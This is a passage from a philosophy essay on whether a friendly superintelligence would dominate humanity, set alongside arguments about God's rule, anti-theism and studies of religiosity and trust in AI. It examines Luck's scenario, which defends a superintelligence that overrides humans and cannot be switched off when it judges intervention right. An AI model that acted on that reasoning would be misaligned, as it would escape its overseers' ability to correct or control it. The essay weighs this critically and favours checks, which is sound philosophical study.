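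He applies each of Sparrow's reasons to God. If a machine that acted only for our good would be a benevolent dictator, so is God. If consulting people is not enough unless they can also overthrow the ruler, God would still have dominated them had he asked their views before sending a flood. We can't look God in the eye as equals either. Sparrow also doubted whether a machine that could never want to harm us would be an agent. But theists think God is an agent even though he can't want anything evil, so perhaps a machine with fixed desires could be one too.

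Luck finds no relevant difference between the two cases. He also notes that Pettit suggested in *Republicanism* (1997) that perhaps only "god-like" or "machine-like" creatures could keep a republic free of domination. Pettit may have meant only that human officials are hard to trust. But under his own theory, citizens who couldn't remove such rulers would be dominated.

### Optimal freedom

Luck avoids the conclusion by revising the argument's first premise. He imagines a friendly superintelligence that gives humanity marvellous technology but cannot act against human interests. People grow decadent despite its efforts. Fearing they will lose their luxury, they decide to attack any alien civilization that has a superintelligence or is close to building one, and humanity eventually destroys or dominates all sentient life. In a second version, the machine can act against human interests when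 that is right, and it stops the attack before it begins.

The second future is better. Luck infers that we should want to be "optimally" free rather than "maximally" free. An optimally free person has as much freedom as is possible under a dominator who interferes only when it is right to. Such a dominator would also weigh the downsides of interfering, so it would leave alone a parent who scolded a child a little too harshly but stop one who punished a child with a lighted cigarette.

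If the humans in the example could switch the machine off, they would presumably do so before launching their warships, so a ruler entirely under its subjects' control can't be relied on to protect outsiders from them. Republicans who insist that rulers must be accountable to their subjects seldom have to consider what those subjects might do to outsiders.

But the example justifies a much narrower power than a ruler has. A machine could guard the edge of the solar system and turn back warships without being able to decide where people live or whom they marry. Pettit objects seriously only to power over basic liberties, which don't include the freedom to exterminate one's neighbours. A machine with only this power would therefore dominate people very little, if at all.

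Luck also writes that we should not want so much freedom that we "cannot be dominated for the right reasons". The phrase is odd because domination is a standing condition. The machine has the same power on an ordinary day as on the day it stops the fleet. It can interfere for the right reasons, but anyone who wants to allow this must also accept its power to interfere for the wrong ones, which is what Sparrow fears.

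Readers of the story know that the machine is right because the author tells them so, but people deciding whether to build such a machine would not know. Suppose it would intervene ten times in a century and be right nine times. If nobody could check it, its one mistake would be permanent. If people could check it, they might reverse the mistake, but they might also block some of the nine good interventions. Which arrangement is better depends on how often each party would be wrong and how bad the mistakes would be, and a story about aliens is not evidence of either.

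Luck also cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents should keep some uncontrolled power over their children, because removing it entirely would damage the children's care and their intimacy with their parents. This directly answers Alimi, who holds that such power is always unjust. But it gives little support for leaving a machine unchecked, because inspecting a machine that ran the water supply would not damage any comparable intimacy. Gheaus also asks parents to uphold the least dominating arrangement they can, and the same rule applied to machines would require as many checks as people could devise.

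Luck is not confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of dominator. He claims only that if it were, the loss of freedom would not make its existence bad. Even this goes a little too far, because a loss can be worth accepting and still be bad, as when a man agrees to have his leg amputated to save his life.

### Whether to want such a ruler

Luck borrows the idea of wanting God not to exist from a separate debate in the philosophy of religion. The philosopher Thomas Nagel wrote that he hoped there was no God, because he didn't want the universe to be like that. Kahane's *Should We Want God to Exist?* (2011) named this attitude anti-theism and argued that it is coherent and might be correct. An anti-theist thinks that God's existence is not a good thing, even if she believes that he exists and is perfectly good. Luck and Ellerby's *Should We Want God Not to Exist?*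 defended the hope that there is no God, so Luck already knew the position when he used it to test Sparrow's argument.

In a passage quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Axiology of Theism*, Guy Kahane of Oxford asks theists to compare the actual world, in which they believe God exists, with the most similar possible world in which he does not. He is not asking anyone to imagine that God dies or that nothing exists.

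Kahane's *Is Anti-Theism Incoherent?* argues that an ambiguity invalidates one argument for thinking that a perfectly good God's existence can't make things worse overall. According to that argument, such a God permits a drawback only if it is necessary for a greater good or to prevent a greater evil. Domination might be a drawback the argument doesn't cover. If God dominates people simply by being what he is, then once he has made them he can't prevent it, however good he is, because he can't stop being God. His goodness affects how he uses his power, but it could still be better if nobody had that power.

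Domination could be a real drawback of God's existence and still be worth accepting for the benefits. Kahane (2018) argues in *If There Is a Hole, It Is Not God Shaped* that the things that might make God's existence attractive, such as cosmic justice or an afterlife, could also exist without God, so the most desirable possible worlds are godless. The parallel question about a superintelligence is whether people could have its cures and forecasts without its rule, a much more practical question that engineers might be able to answer.

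The two wishes also differ in whether people can act on them. Nobody can create God or prevent him from existing, so anti-theism is only an attitude, but people can decide whether to build a superintelligence, at least for now. A woman may wish she had not been born in a monarchy, live in it contentedly, and still vote against founding a new one.

### Rejecting both, accepting both, or finding a difference

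If God and a friendly superintelligence dominate people in the same way, one consistent response is to reject both. Bakunin would have done so gladly. An atheist republican can easily follow him, since she doesn't think there is a God to give up. Luck tries to make this response harder to accept by imagining an alien civilization so advanced that it could interfere with us whenever it liked, and so benevolent that it would do so only when it was right. He finds it suspect to wish that such beings didn't exist. But a republican need not wish that, because she can be glad they exist and still regret that no one can check them.

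Someone else might accept both rulers, as Luck would if the machine were good enough. But the same reasoning seems to excuse a sufficiently good slave-owner, since it implies that slaves would be optimally free if their owner let them do as they pleased and interfered only when it was right. Luck could answer that no real owner is so reliable, but then the only thing wrong with gentle slavery would be the risk that it stops being gentle. Many republicans believe that the slave has a complaint even if there is no such risk.

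Some theologians say that God is not a rival agent and so takes nothing from the people he rules, which makes him a poor model for a machine. For those who think of God as a person, the best candidate for a difference between him and other unchecked rulers is his necessary goodness. A slave-owner may take to drink, go bankrupt or leave his slaves to a cruel nephew, and a machine may develop a fault, but the God of classical theism can't go wrong in any of these ways.

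Sparrow's standard seems to support this. He wrote that freedom would be safe under a being unable to act against our interests because it could never want to. Luck mentions God's inability to want evil only to show that fixed desires are compatible with agency. He might have treated it as the difference he was looking for between God and a machine, since God has by nature something close to what engineers would have to build into the machine.

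Alimi's reply still applies, because a God who cannot do wrong could still act against our interests. He might have good but hidden reasons to ruin somebody, so his subjects remain at risk.

But people ruled by a good God do not face the same risk as a slave. Suppose two people each go to court over the ownership of a house, one before a judge who may take a bribe and the other before a judge who can't be bribed or mistaken. Either may lose the house, but only the first is in danger of losing it unjustly. Diane was not wronged when her father took back what she had grabbed. Alimi has shown that God's goodness gives no one security against loss, but not that it leaves anyone exposed to mistreatment, which is what republicans usually mention when they explain why a master's power is frightening.

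Alimi can answer that the second litigant is dominated because she too has no appeal. If so, God's hidden reasons are irrelevant, because she would have no appeal even if the judge explained every ruling. The disagreement is then about why people want control over a ruler. If they want it as protection against abuse and error, a judge who cannot err makes it unnecessary, and necessary goodness is a real difference between God and other masters. If they want it because it is part of being someone whose say counts, no amount of goodness in the ruler can replace it. The first view better explains why people care about appeals, but the second explains why an adult might resent an infallible guardian, and some of that resentment seems reasonable.

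An artificial ruler would dominate its subjects on both views. They would have no control over it, and its goodness would not be a necessary part of its nature. Engineers could make a machine very reliable, but a later version could still be worse, or an unfamiliar situation could bring out an aim that nobody had noticed. Even if the machine always behaved well, its subjects could not tell it apart from one that was going to fail.

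Believers have a version of this problem too, because although God can't do wrong in classical theism, a person still has to decide whether the being who governs her life is that God. Job's experience gave him some reason to wonder. Her assurance that this being won't wrong her is only as good as her grounds for believing it is God. Even perfect knowledge of what a machine is would not give her that assurance, because a machine can go wrong.

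Alimi's solution requires God to give others the power to block him, and it is unclear how anyone could block an omnipotent being. But a machine could be blocked if its builders gave a court control of its power supply and left the machine no means of taking that control back. The people would then not be at its mercy. This design would satisfy Sparrow but not Luck, because the people could also switch the machine off on the eve of their attack on the aliens.

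### Does thinking about God make people trust machines?

Luck says he wants to challenge Sparrow's worry with psychological research suggesting that people who think about God become more favourable to AI. He cites Karataş and Cutright's *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making* (2023), which reports eight preregistered experiments with 2,462 participants in total.

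The researchers randomly assigned half of the participants to an experience meant to bring God to mind. *Research Suggests Thinking About God Makes People More Likely to Trust AI*, an account from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, where Keisha Cutright teaches marketing, describes some of the methods. In one study, people wrote about what God meant to them. In another, they listened to either religious or secular music in the waiting room of a dental clinic. They then considered recommendations from humans or AI on subjects including films, food, mutual funds and dental procedures.

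Karataş and Cutright found that people who had been thinking about God relied less on human recommenders and were more willing to consider the AI's suggestions. Cutright told the Fuqua School of Business that the usual preference for human advice shrank to nearer 50/50 in many situations but did not reverse. Two of the experiments examined why, and suggested that thoughts of God make people feel small, which reminds them how fallible human beings are. Another tested whether people find God and AI mysterious in the same way, and the results did not support that explanation. The paper also drew on data from 53,563 people in 21 countries about their use of robo-advisers, which are programs that recommend investments. Such data can support a link with religion but can't establish its cause, because religious and less religious people differ in many other ways.

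The experimental result has not held up well. Moore, Schroeder and colleagues (2024), in *Does thinking about God increase acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making?*, repeated the five online experiments, following the original procedures closely. FORRT's *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records the attempt as a failure. None of the five effects differed significantly from zero. In the first four experiments, the correlations between thinking about God and relying on AI were 0.03, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.00. A correlation of 0.03 means that one variable accounts for less than 0.1 per cent of the variation in the other.

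Moore and colleagues did not repeat the other three experiments, and they could not explain why the published effects might have failed to appear. In *Reply to Moore et al*, Karataş and Cutright (2024) wrote that the size of the effect might depend on whether participants actually carried out the task about God and on what they thought of AI beforehand. Either could be true, but the effect is fragile at best, since it disappeared when other researchers followed the same instructions.

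*How Thinking About God Transforms Self Recognition and AI Preferences*, a Japanese preprint, complicates the proposed mechanism. In it, 168 people from three religious groups, and then 120 Christians and Shintoists, wrote about either God or their daily activities. Writing about God made them feel smaller, but it did not change how they saw human imperfection or their preferences about AI, which the researchers measured with computer-generated art and investment decisions. The researchers suggest that this is because many people in Japan think of the divine as close to them and more nearly their equal, rather than absolute.

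Religious people may still be more open to AI for other reasons. Zheng, Law and colleagues (2026), in *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, surveyed 695 Americans in two preregistered studies. They found that more religious people asked chatbots for moral advice more often, whether religiosity was measured by self-description or by how often people prayed and went to services. This seemed to be mainly because religious people seek moral advice more often from all sorts of sources. A belief that chatbots have moral authority played a smaller part. Because these were surveys rather than experiments, they neither confirm nor refute Karataş and Cutright's claim about the effect of thinking about God.

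All of these studies measure attitudes, so they don't show whether rule by a machine would be legitimate. The participants were choosing whether to take advice they were free to ignore, which is very different from submitting to a ruler. Even if every believer welcomed rule by a machine, Alimi and Sparrow could reply that people can welcome a ruler who dominates them, as slaves sometimes love their masters.

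Cutright's advice to businesses is more relevant to domination than the results are. She told the Fuqua School of Business that companies could use "subtle reminders of the smallness of mankind" to make customers more open to AI recommendations. This is ordinary, if unattractive, marketing for a firm that sells investment advice, but a government that did it would be encouraging its subjects to feel too small to question it.
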